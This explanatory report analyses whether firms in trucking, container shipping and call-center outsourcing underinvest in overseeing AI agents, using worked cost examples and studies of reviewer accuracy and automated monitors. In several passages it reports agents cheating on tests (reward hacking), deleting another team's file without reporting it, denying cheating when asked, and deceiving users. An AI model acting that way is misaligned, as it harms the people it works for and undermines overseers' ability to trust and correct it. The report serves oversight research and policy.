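# Can costly AI oversight survive in thin-margin commodity industries?

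## The question, the terms and the three industries

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, taking actions such as issuing a refund or driving a truck, without a person approving each step. Agents make mistakes, so a firm that uses them (the deploying firm) usually spends money on oversight, meaning everything it does to notice and correct those mistakes. Oversight includes human review, in which a person checks an agent's action or output before or after it takes effect, and automated monitoring, in which software, often a second AI model, checks the agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. In an industry where customers see little difference between suppliers, a firm that pays for oversight may lose business to one that does not.

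Suppose two outsourcing companies answer refund requests for online shops. Both buy the same AI agent and quote a price per request. The first employs people to check the riskier decisions and reverse the bad ones. The second has no reviewers and quotes three cents less. A shop comparing the two sees the price at once, but it learns about wrongly refused refunds slowly, through complaints, and may never learn about customers who gave up without complaining. If the shop picks the cheaper quote, the first company has to cut its price to win the work back, and dismissing its reviewers is the quickest way to afford that. The open question is whether firms in such markets buy too little oversight and, if so, through what mechanism.

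### Agents and the ways of overseeing them

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, describes the work in detail. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh explain that builders of agents join a large language model to an "action layer". The model turns a user's goal into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan with tools, files and outside services. The user therefore hands over both the job and the judgment about how to do it. Errors can enter when the model misreads the goal, when it draws up the plan, or when a tool fails.

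Research and policy focus mostly on checking an agent's work afterward, which Passi and Singh call post-hoc auditing. One of their cases shows why a quick look at the result is a weak check. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group, and because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed, the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. A refund agent could likewise get the right answers for a wrong reason, then start making errors when the mix of requests changes.

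Real-time monitoring can stop an error before it does damage, but whoever is watching has to interpret fast-moving information while the agent keeps working. In the laboratory, one researcher got around this with a simple plot of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If the legs did not alternate, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong.

Steering happens before the agent starts. The firm limits which files and services the agent can reach, sets a budget, requires approval for consequential actions or writes fuller instructions. Steering also has a running cost. In a small experiment at the laboratory, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with sparse ones, but it used more tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs.

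Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know the system's limits, can see enough of what it is doing and have real control over it. An approval button alone adds little to any of these. Builders often supply the button and neglect the rest, since a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a readable account of an agent's work. This is a problem in a price-driven market, because clients may be unable to tell cheap oversight from effective oversight. The laboratory was probably a favorable setting, since scientists have professional reasons to care how an agent reached its answer. A call-center supervisor with a queue of customers has weaker reasons and less time.

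### What counts as underinvestment

A firm underinvests in oversight when it leaves out oversight that would prevent more harm than it costs. Let *x* be the firm's spending on oversight per case, and let *H(x)* be the expected harm per case at that level of spending, counting harm to the firm, its customers and third parties. The best level for everyone taken together, *x\**, minimizes *x* + *H(x)*, and a firm underinvests when its *x* is below *x\**. Because *x\** can be small, a firm can spend very little on oversight without underinvesting.

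Invented figures for the refund companies show the difference. Suppose the agent decides one request in 100 wrongly and each wrong decision does $30 of harm on average, so the expected harm is 30 cents per request. A person can check a request for 50 cents and catches 80% of the errors. Checking every request would then cost 50 cents per request to prevent 24 cents of harm. Suppose also that software costing half a cent per request can flag the riskiest 5% of requests, and that these contain 60% of the errors. Having people check only the flagged requests, known as targeted review, would cost three cents per request, including the software, and prevent about 14 cents of harm.

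On these numbers, a company can leave 95% of its requests unreviewed and still be doing well, but it is underinvesting if it doesn't spend the three cents, even if nobody ever complains. Not spending them may still make sense for the company. If its harm share (the fraction of the harm it ends up paying for through damages, premiums or lost customers) is one tenth, spending the three cents saves it less than a cent and a half. In practice, *x\** depends on what review costs and catches, and it could be close to zero for a reliable agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

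### How well the three industries fit

In a thin-margin commodity industry, buyers choose mainly on price, operating margins are low, and rivals quickly copy whatever cuts costs. (Operating margin is profit from operations, before interest and tax, as a share of revenue.) These buyers will not pay extra for oversight they cannot see, and a firm with a low margin has little profit to fund it. If one firm saves money by cutting oversight, its rivals can soon do the same, and the market price can fall as a result.

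Trucking, shipping and call-center outsourcing fit this description to very different degrees. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the US trucking industry's research body, surveys carriers every year, and Transport Topics' *Truck operating costs rose 3.4% in 2025, ATRI finds* gives the margins by sector. The shipping analysts Alphaliner average the results of the leading container lines, and Global Maritime Hub's *Carrier profitability rebounds as freight rates and trade mix boost margins* reports the latest average. The call-center figures come from the accounts of two large outsourcers, in Teleperformance's *2026 first half results* (2026) and Concentrix's quarterly results (2026).

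| Segment | Period | Operating margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload | 2025 | 0.4% | Transport Topics |
| Refrigerated trucking | 2025 | 0.6% | Transport Topics |
| Flatbed trucking | 2025 | −0.5% | Transport Topics |
| Tank trucking | 2025 | 4.0% | Transport Topics |
| Less-than-truckload | 2025 | 11.6% | Transport Topics |
| Leading container lines | April–June 2026 | 11.2% | Global Maritime Hub |
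| Teleperformance, core services | January–June 2026 | 10.5%, before one-off items | Teleperformance |
| Concentrix | March–May 2026 | 3.9%; 11.9% adjusted | Concentrix |

Truckload carriers, which typically fill a whole trailer for one customer, come closest to the definition. At an average cost of $2.21 a mile, a 0.4% margin is about nine-tenths of a cent of profit per mile, after a 2.3% loss in 2024. Oversight that added one cent a mile would eliminate that profit unless customers paid for it. For comparison, ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) puts the industry's average premium for liability and cargo insurance at 10.6 cents a mile.

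The evidence that shippers choose on price is less direct. Costs per mile reached a record in 2025 while freight rates stagnated, and carriers responded by cutting their truck counts by 2.4% and their non-driver staff by 7.8%, according to ATRI's (2026) survey summary. Rates rose in early 2026 mainly because capacity had been shrinking for a long time, not because freight had increased. If shippers had cared a great deal which carrier they used, the squeeze on carriers' margins would probably have been milder. As for copying, equipment costs per mile differed by only 5.1 cents across truckload fleets ranging from five trucks to more than 1,000. This suggests that no fleet size had a large advantage in equipment costs, although ATRI links the narrow gap to the unusual market of 2025.

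Less-than-truckload carriers don't fit the description of a thin-margin commodity industry. They combine many customers' freight in one trailer, which requires a network of terminals that a newcomer cannot set up in a season, so their margins are healthy. Fleets with more than 1,000 trucks also earned healthy margins in 2025.

Container lines fit the definition in some years and fall far outside it in others. The leading lines averaged a margin of −0.2% in the decade before the pandemic and 57.4% in the first quarter of 2022, according to Alphaliner data reported in Splash247's *Liner average operating margins break all records*. Maersk's *Interim Report Q3* (2023) shows that its ocean business made $8.7 billion on revenue of $18.0 billion in the third quarter of 2022 and lost $27 million on revenue of $7.9 billion a year later. Average margins were even lower in the first three quarters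 of 2009, at between −17% and −19%, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Average Operating Margins of Main Carriers by Quarter*.

The past year has repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. In the last quarter of 2025 the average margin was 5.3%, and three of the big lines lost money on shipping, according to Global Maritime Hub's *Container shipping remains in financial supercycle despite margin fall*. In the third quarter of 2026 the whole Maersk group earned an operating profit of $3.3 billion on revenue of $18.1 billion, a margin of about 18%, according to Maersk's *Financial Reports* (2026). Its ocean business loaded 0.8% less cargo than a year earlier at an average rate 46% higher, and Maersk's chief executive conceded that rates could not stay at that level, the Yicai journalist 马 (2026) reported in *航运巨头前三季度营收超3100亿*.

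Those swings are evidence that container shipping is a commodity. Maersk's *Interim Report Q1* (2026) describes rates that fell because the industry had too many ships, then jumped when conflict broke out in the Middle East. Neither cause has much to do with the quality of any one line's service, though Maersk does advertise its reliability, so price is presumably not all its customers consider. Copying among lines is also well documented. BCG's *Battling Overcapacity in Container Shipping* describes lines that bought larger ships to lower the cost of each container slot, which added to the glut and pushed prices down further. Because the same companies go through rich and poor years, researchers can examine whether their care for safety changes with their profits. However, container lines are only one branch of shipping, and tankers and bulk carriers have their own cycles.

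"Thin-margin" is the wrong description for the large call-center outsourcers. Teleperformance earned a recurring margin of 13.6% across the group in the first half of 2026, and 33.0% in specialized services such as interpreting and visa applications. After restructuring costs and other charges, the group's operating profit was still €430 million on revenue of €4,883 million, or 8.8%. Concentrix would have had an operating margin of nearly 6% in its latest quarter without the $1.05 billion write-down listed in Quartr's *Concentrix (CNXC) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. With the write-down, StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) gives a margin of −37.1%. A write-down lowers the recorded value of past acquisitions or other assets, but it doesn't use cash that could pay reviewers. Small outsourcers may well have lower margins than these two.

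Call centers look more like the other industries on price and copying. Teleperformance reports that work is moving faster to cheaper countries, and that automation and tougher competition have sharply reduced its content-moderation business. It had more than 1,100 AI projects running in June 2026, 2.3 times as many as a year before, and Concentrix reported a 400% rise in deals for its own AI products. Some clients buy on other terms. Teleperformance sells outcomes in sales, debt collection and customer retention, and these services together with back-office work make up over 15% of its revenue. Call centers therefore differ from truckload freight in having some room to pay for checking despite strong price competition. If outsourcers skimp on oversight as well, low margins cannot be the whole explanation.

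### What older evidence can and cannot show about agents

AI agents are too new in trucking, shipping and call centers to have a long safety record, but the firms themselves have one, built over decades of decisions about maintenance, crews, training and supervision. Managers deciding how much to spend on overseeing agents face much the same incentives as they did in those earlier decisions. In both cases, the firm pays now to prevent harm that may come later or never, and that would fall partly on others.

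Agents differ from employees in how their errors are distributed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss agents that shop on people's behalf, and observe that their mistakes can distort market prices unless they are independent and average out to zero. They also note that a firm can duplicate an improvement across all its agents. A fault can spread the same way. If clerks handling 100,000 refund requests err independently on one request in 100, the total will be close to 1,000 errors every time. If there is a one-in-100 chance that a shared fault makes the agent wrong on every request, the average is the same, but the outcome is either no errors or 100,000. Even a tiny sample would expose such a fault, so cheap checks may be quite effective. But the harm grows with every request until someone checks, and the final cost may exceed what the firm owns.

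The other difference is that agents can leave complete logs. A supervisor can review each message and each use of a tool, which is impossible with a clerk's train of thought. But the logs can take a long time to read. In a test that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking the model to summarize its reasons is no substitute for reading the logs, since such explanations are often incomplete or wrong. A firm in a hurry may therefore collect logs and never read them. After a serious accident, an injured customer's lawyer or an insurer has a much stronger reason to do so.

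## What oversight of AI agents costs and what it catches

A firm that oversees its AI agents pays for reviewers' time, computing for automated monitoring, and keeping reviewers skilled. Oversight also causes delays and false alarms. In return, the firm catches some of its agents' errors. The number depends on how often the agents err, what share of their errors falls in cases that someone reviews, and what share of those the reviewer notices.

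### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm handles a case for $5.00 at a margin of 4%, or $0.20. A reviewer who earns $18 an hour spends two minutes on each case, so one review costs $0.60. The agent makes an error in one of every 200 cases, and each error does $300 of harm, which averages $1.50 per case. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the cases they see.

Review prevents *e* × *h* × *c* × *d* of harm per case, where *e* is the agent's error rate, *h* is the harm per error, *c* is the share of all errors that fall in reviewed cases, and *d* is the reviewers' detection rate. The share *c* is 1 when the firm reviews every case and 0.1 when it reviews a random tenth. Software that flags risky cases can raise *c* without adding reviews, and the table assumes that the tenth of cases it flags contains 80% of the errors.

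| Policy | Review cost per case | Harm prevented per case | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review a random tenth | $0.06 | $0.105 | $0.045 |
| Review the flagged tenth | $0.06 | $0.84 | $0.78 |
| Review every case | $0.60 | $1.05 | $0.45 |

Targeted review and full review are both better than no review, but going from targeted to full review costs another $0.54 per case and prevents only another $0.21 of harm. In 1,000 cases the agent makes five errors, and four of them are among the 100 flagged cases. Each check takes 60 cents of a reviewer's time and prevents an average of $8.40 of harm for a flagged case, but only about $0.23 for one of the other 900.

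The table leaves out the cost of the flagging software. Targeted review remains the better choice as long as the software costs less than 33 cents per case.

With the other figures unchanged, full review is best only if the agent errs more often than about once in 78 cases. Targeted review is best between that rate and about one error in 2,800 cases. If errors are rarer still, even six cents spent on review costs more than it saves.

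Full review would cost the firm in the example three times its margin. Targeted review would cost 30% of the margin, which is still a lot to give up if someone else would have paid for the harm.

### How often reviewers notice an error

Recent experiments suggest that a detection rate of 70% is generous. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are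 sure.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a much lower rate. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each command or leave the decision to an automated check called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

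Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so people at work may be more careful than the testers were. Still, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of such requests. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when a decision looks important.

In the worked example, reviewing every case costs $0.60 and prevents $0.59 of harm at a 39% detection rate, but only $0.20 at 13.6%. Targeted review is still worthwhile at both rates, since it costs $0.06 and prevents $0.47 of harm at the higher rate and $0.16 at the lower.

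Reviewers may also be more alert when they see only flagged cases. In the example, one in 25 flagged cases contains an error, compared with one in 200 of all cases. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The samples are small, but the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty.

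Catching more errors probably takes reviewers longer. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. If careful review in the worked example took four minutes instead of two, checking every case would cost $1.20 per case, and reviewers would have to catch 80% of errors to justify that cost.

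Reviewers who work with automated monitoring are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI support, about 7%, a pathologist dropped a correct judgment in favor of wrong AI advice. In another 29, a pathologist corrected a mistake by following good advice. Under time pressure, pathologists switched to wrong answers about as often, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger.

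The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A firm that pays reviewers per case or sets strict quotas discourages corrections in the same way, because extra work on one case leaves less time for others.

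Better review software may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they read the usual step-by-step record. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In the example, a display like this would lower the 60-cent cost of a review without changing the detection rate.

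### How often agents go wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the task, so no single figure can replace the one-in-200 rate in the example. The best recent comparison of models measures a narrower problem called reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by satisfying the test of success without doing the job properly. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of this behavior in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

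Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result.

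These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote for testing, and they exclude honest mistakes, so a call center would probably see different rates. The differences between models are more informative. If models differed as much in ordinary work, a firm might prevent more harm by choosing a different model than by hiring reviewers.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. UK AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

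Errors can spread from one agent to another, although the formula in the example treats them as independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A firm whose agents share records of past cases may therefore have to remove a bad decision from those records as well as reverse it.

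The average harm per error can mislead in a similar way. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints from users about agents so far. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are presumably more likely to post about dramatic incidents. Even so, the ratings suggest that an average of $300 per error could consist of many trivial mistakes and a few ruinous ones. Software that finds 80% of errors but misses the ruinous ones would then be worth much less than the table implies.

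Two agents with the same error rate can also need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for finding the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen reliability target. The method depends most on whether the firm can identify the wrong cases and send them to a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two systems only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% target. At 60 cents a review, that gap would cost almost six cents per case, more than a quarter of the margin in the example, and a buyer who compared agents only on accuracy would miss it.

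### What automated monitoring costs

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Tech Policy Press), write that a bank using agents to sign up new clients would have to pay to store and process records of the agents' steps, run software that detects failures as they happen, and employ people who can judge the alerts. Computing used to be a serious obstacle to monitoring every case, but they report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one monitoring system from 23% to about 1%.

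Anthropic's own account supports the figure. The system uses classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version added 23.7% to computing costs. A more accurate design, which reads each answer together with the question, raised computing costs by 50%. Anthropic then added a first check that needs very little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier. The final version adds roughly 1% to computing costs, an estimate based on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the conference paper on the system, reports a 40-fold saving compared with the more accurate design alone.

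Suppose the agent in the worked example costs 25 cents per case to run, which is also an invented figure. A 23.7% overhead would add about six cents per case, as much as the whole cost of targeted human review, while a 1% overhead would add a quarter of a cent.

The saving doesn't automatically carry over to a firm that handles insurance claims or books freight. Anthropic's low-compute first check reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't access these, so it depends on the model's builder to offer the check. The classifiers also look for a few well-defined kinds of dangerous content. Deciding whether an agent has refused a valid claim requires reading the policy, the customer's history and perhaps a photograph of the damage, which takes more computing.

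Other evidence suggests that cheap screening can work on agents' errors too. In the blog post *Stop running an LLM judge on every agent call*, the developer Jain describes a system in which a second model graded every action and cost more to run than the agent itself. As an alternative, Jain cites an experiment in which a small detector, trained to recognize cheating in records of agents' work, was nearly as accurate as a full AI judge at about a ten-thousandth of the cost. When set to falsely flag 5% of honest runs, it caught 83% of the cheating. That is slightly better than the flagging software in the worked example, though the detector looked only for cheating.

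Builders may also absorb the cost. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, it stopped charging them for the computing the check uses.

### Delay, false alarms and the upkeep of reviewers

When a person must approve an action before it takes effect, a 60-cent review also makes the customer and the agent wait until a reviewer is free. Passi and Singh note that agents lose much of their practical value when people have to review every action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes a similar point about coding sessions that last for hours, and reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The automated check may also have a small effect on speed and cost, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

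A firm can avoid most of the delay by reviewing cases afterward, but only if it can still undo the mistakes. It can pay a wrongly refused refund a day later, but a wrong load is more expensive to correct once the truck has left.

False alarms take up reviewers' time, and they may do more harm by leading reviewers to expect that flagged cases are fine. In the worked example, 96 of every 100 flagged cases are fine. Security teams have had this problem for years. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a burnout rate of 71%. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid.

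More accurate software would greatly reduce this burden. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's report that, on real traffic, auto mode wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the ones it should have stopped. If a monitor did as well in the worked example, it would raise about eight alarms per 1,000 cases, and roughly half of them would be real errors. Reviewing the alarms would cost half a cent per case. However, the paper also reports that the miss rate was much higher in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, and many disputes over refunds and claims are similarly ambiguous.

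When software blocks actions without asking a person, customers bear the burden of false alarms. The first version of Anthropic's content classifiers caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, and the newer version refuses 0.05%. At those rates, a firm with a million cases a year would wrongly turn away 3,800 customers with the first version and 500 with the newer one.

Keeping reviewers skilled is the oversight cost that firms can put off longest. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but one would expect more skilled programmers to fix more defects. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so hiring people who use agents often would not replace knowledge of the work.

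That knowledge may fade when agents do the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review decades of automation research and argue that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities reviewers need. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests in a row stop reading them. Their remedies include training reviewers to recognize fatigue, rotating them between duties and giving them regular practice in the underlying work.

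Practice costs money because reviewers are paid for time in which they clear no cases. If the reviewers in the worked example spent a tenth of their paid hours practicing, a review would cost 67 cents instead of 60. A firm could skip practice for a year or two and rely on what its staff learned before the agents arrived. It would save money immediately, but the loss of skill might not show until an agent made an unusual mistake.

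Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to whole professions. People become experts by doing routine work, so when agents take over entry-level jobs, fewer people will learn enough to check the agents later. This argument rests on an economic model, not measurements. If the argument is right, no single firm can solve the problem cheaply, because the reviewers it trains can leave for competitors.

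### Whether AI can check AI

If people catch so few errors and cost so much, a firm might have another AI model do the checking. Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence for doing so. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and this rate did not fall during long sessions. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of that gap.

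The nonprofit evaluator METR has collected cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived their users. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record, so METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring, if used, could have caught every case. Many firms still don't rely on such monitoring. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

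The main objection to automated checks is that similar models may miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence as "correlated blind spots" spread. Suppose two automated checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% do, and the second check adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 12% of errors get past both.

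Even then, the second check catches a further 8% of all errors, worth 12 cents per case in the worked example. If it costs a cent, the firm should buy it. The danger is that the firm believes 4% of errors get through when the true figure is 12%, and dismisses its human reviewers as a result.

One AI check can also influence another. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that received a false claim from an earlier screening of the same work. The claim could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. A firm that adds a second monitor should therefore probably withhold the first monitor's conclusion until the second has reached its own.

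Human reviewers may also miss the same dangerous commands that the software misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode caught, or about 15%, so they did worse on the commands where their help was needed. Presumably the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognize as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone, but would have interrupted a person for every command.

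A human reviewer is more useful when they can judge something the software cannot. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The agents often traced faults through code and logs, while the scientist looked at plots and asked whether the results made physical sense. The scientist caught between 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialized agents introduced. Similarly, someone reviewing a refund might phone the customer or look up the delivery instead of rereading the agent's conversation.

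A firm can also use a few reviewers to estimate how many errors its monitor misses. In the worked example, reviewing a random 1% of the unflagged cases would cost about half a cent per case. Out of 100,000 cases, the firm would review 900 and expect one error among them. If the monitor stopped working and flagged cases at random, the sample would contain four or five errors. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would need several such samples to be sure whether the monitor was working.

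## Why a firm in a competitive market may buy too little oversight

### One firm's choice

A firm that decides how much to spend on checking its agents weighs the cost of the checks against the part of the harm it would have to pay for itself. Catalini and colleagues express this choice as a formula. The firm picks the verification budget *B* that minimizes

*C(B)* + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − *s(B)*)*L*

*C(B)* is the firm's spending on verification, and *L* is the amount of work it gives to agents. τ is alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intend, so 1 − τ is the share of their work that departs from those intentions. *s(B)* is the share of work the firm can verify, which grows with the budget. The product of (1 − τ), (1 − *s(B)*) and *L* is therefore the amount of work that is both misaligned and unverified. Each unit of that work costs the firm ℓ, whether through the courts, its insurer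 or a damaged reputation.

The firm raises its verification budget until the cost of a little more verification equals the losses it would prevent, or *C′(B)* = ℓ(1 − τ)*L* × *s′(B)*. A lower ℓ shrinks the right-hand side, so the firm stops sooner. When ℓ is zero, verification saves the firm nothing, so it spends as little as it can. In the model, a firm also verifies more when it uses more agents and less when its agents are better aligned.

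In the worked example, the firm charges $5.00 per case, errors cause an average of $1.50 of harm per case, and one review costs $0.60. The harm share corresponds to ℓ. The table shows the firm's spending on review plus its share of the remaining harm.

| Policy | Harm share 0% | Harm share 5% | Harm share 20% | Harm share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $0.075 | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Review the flagged tenth | $0.06 | $0.093 | $0.192 | $0.72 |
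| Review every case | $0.60 | $0.623 | $0.69 | $1.05 |

With a harm share of 20%, targeted review is the firm's cheapest policy. It costs six cents per case and saves the firm about 17 cents, its share of the 84 cents of harm prevented. Full review would cost 60 cents and save the firm only 21 cents, so the firm would lose 39 cents per case. Compared with no review, targeted review saves the firm money if its harm share is above 7%, but full review does so only above 57%.

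The last column gives the total cost to everyone, and targeted review is the cheapest policy there too, so a firm with a harm share of 20% doesn't underinvest. A firm with a harm share of 5% underinvests by dropping review, which saves it less than two cents per case but raises the total cost of review and errors from $0.72 to $1.50.

When reviewers are inattentive, a firm must bear a larger share of the harm from errors before review saves it money. If reviewers caught 39% of errors, as the programmers did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, targeted review would save the firm money only if it bore more than 13% of the harm. If they caught 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured, the threshold would be 37%. At that lower rate, a firm that bore 20% of the harm would dismiss its reviewers, even though they prevented more harm than they cost.

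The formula leaves out the revenue a firm can gain from verification. Catalini and colleagues derive the formula from a fuller profit calculation, in which the firm's output, and therefore its revenue, also depends on the share of work it can verify. A firm with no liability would still buy verification that its customers were willing to pay for.

### Who pays for review when firms compete

The formula does not include competition, so a monopolist with a harm share of 5% would skip review for the same reason as a truckload carrier with hundreds of rivals. But competition limits what a firm can charge for review and reduces the profit the firm would lose if its customers left.

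If every firm in the market begins targeted review at the same time, each firm's costs rise by six cents per case. Some firms turn down work that no longer pays, and the price rises to about $5.06. Cost pass-through, the share of a cost increase that ends up in the price, is close to 100% here. If only one firm begins targeted review, its rivals' costs and the market price stay the same, so the firm's margin falls from 20 cents per case to 14. With full review, it would lose 40 cents per case.

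Even a shared cost can take a long time to reach the price. In a competitive market the pass-through rate is *S*/(*S* + *D*), where *S* is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and *D* is the percentage by which demand shrinks. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, buyers pay 75% of the added cost, or 4.5 of the six cents. Over several years firms can enter and leave the market, so *S* is large and buyers pay nearly all of the added cost. Over a few months, a carrier that already owns its trucks may keep running them for very little profit, so *S* is small and carriers absorb most of the cost. This presumably explains the squeeze on truckload carriers in 2025.

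A firm that pays for review when its competitors don't could recover the cost if buyers paid extra for it. In the example, buyers who suffered all the harm would benefit from review at any charge below 84 cents per case. But a firm without reviewers can also promise review, and a buyer who can't tell the two firms apart has no reason to pay either more.

Rivals then copy whatever is cheapest. Suppose every firm in a market uses targeted review and has a harm share of 5%. One firm drops its reviewers, which saves it six cents per case and costs it 4.2 cents in additional errors. It can now cut its price by a cent to win customers and still keep 0.8 cents of the 1.8-cent gain. Its rivals must either lose work or drop review too. Once they have all dropped it, competition lowers the price by about 1.8 cents and margins return to where they began, while other people bear almost 80 cents more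 harm per case.

Firms that copy each other can also spread good practice. With a harm share of 20%, a firm that introduces targeted review saves about 11 cents per case and can undercut any rival that doesn't do the same.

A firm's harm share may depend on what its rivals do. Part of that share is lost customers, and a dissatisfied customer leaves for good only if another supplier is better. If the other suppliers all review their agents' work, a firm that doesn't will lose its dissatisfied customers permanently. If none of them do, customers who leave will find the same mistakes elsewhere, and the firm will gain its rivals' dissatisfied customers in return. The same market could therefore settle into either widespread review or very little. Hadfield and Koh list how competition affects which agents firms deploy among the questions that economists have yet to answer.

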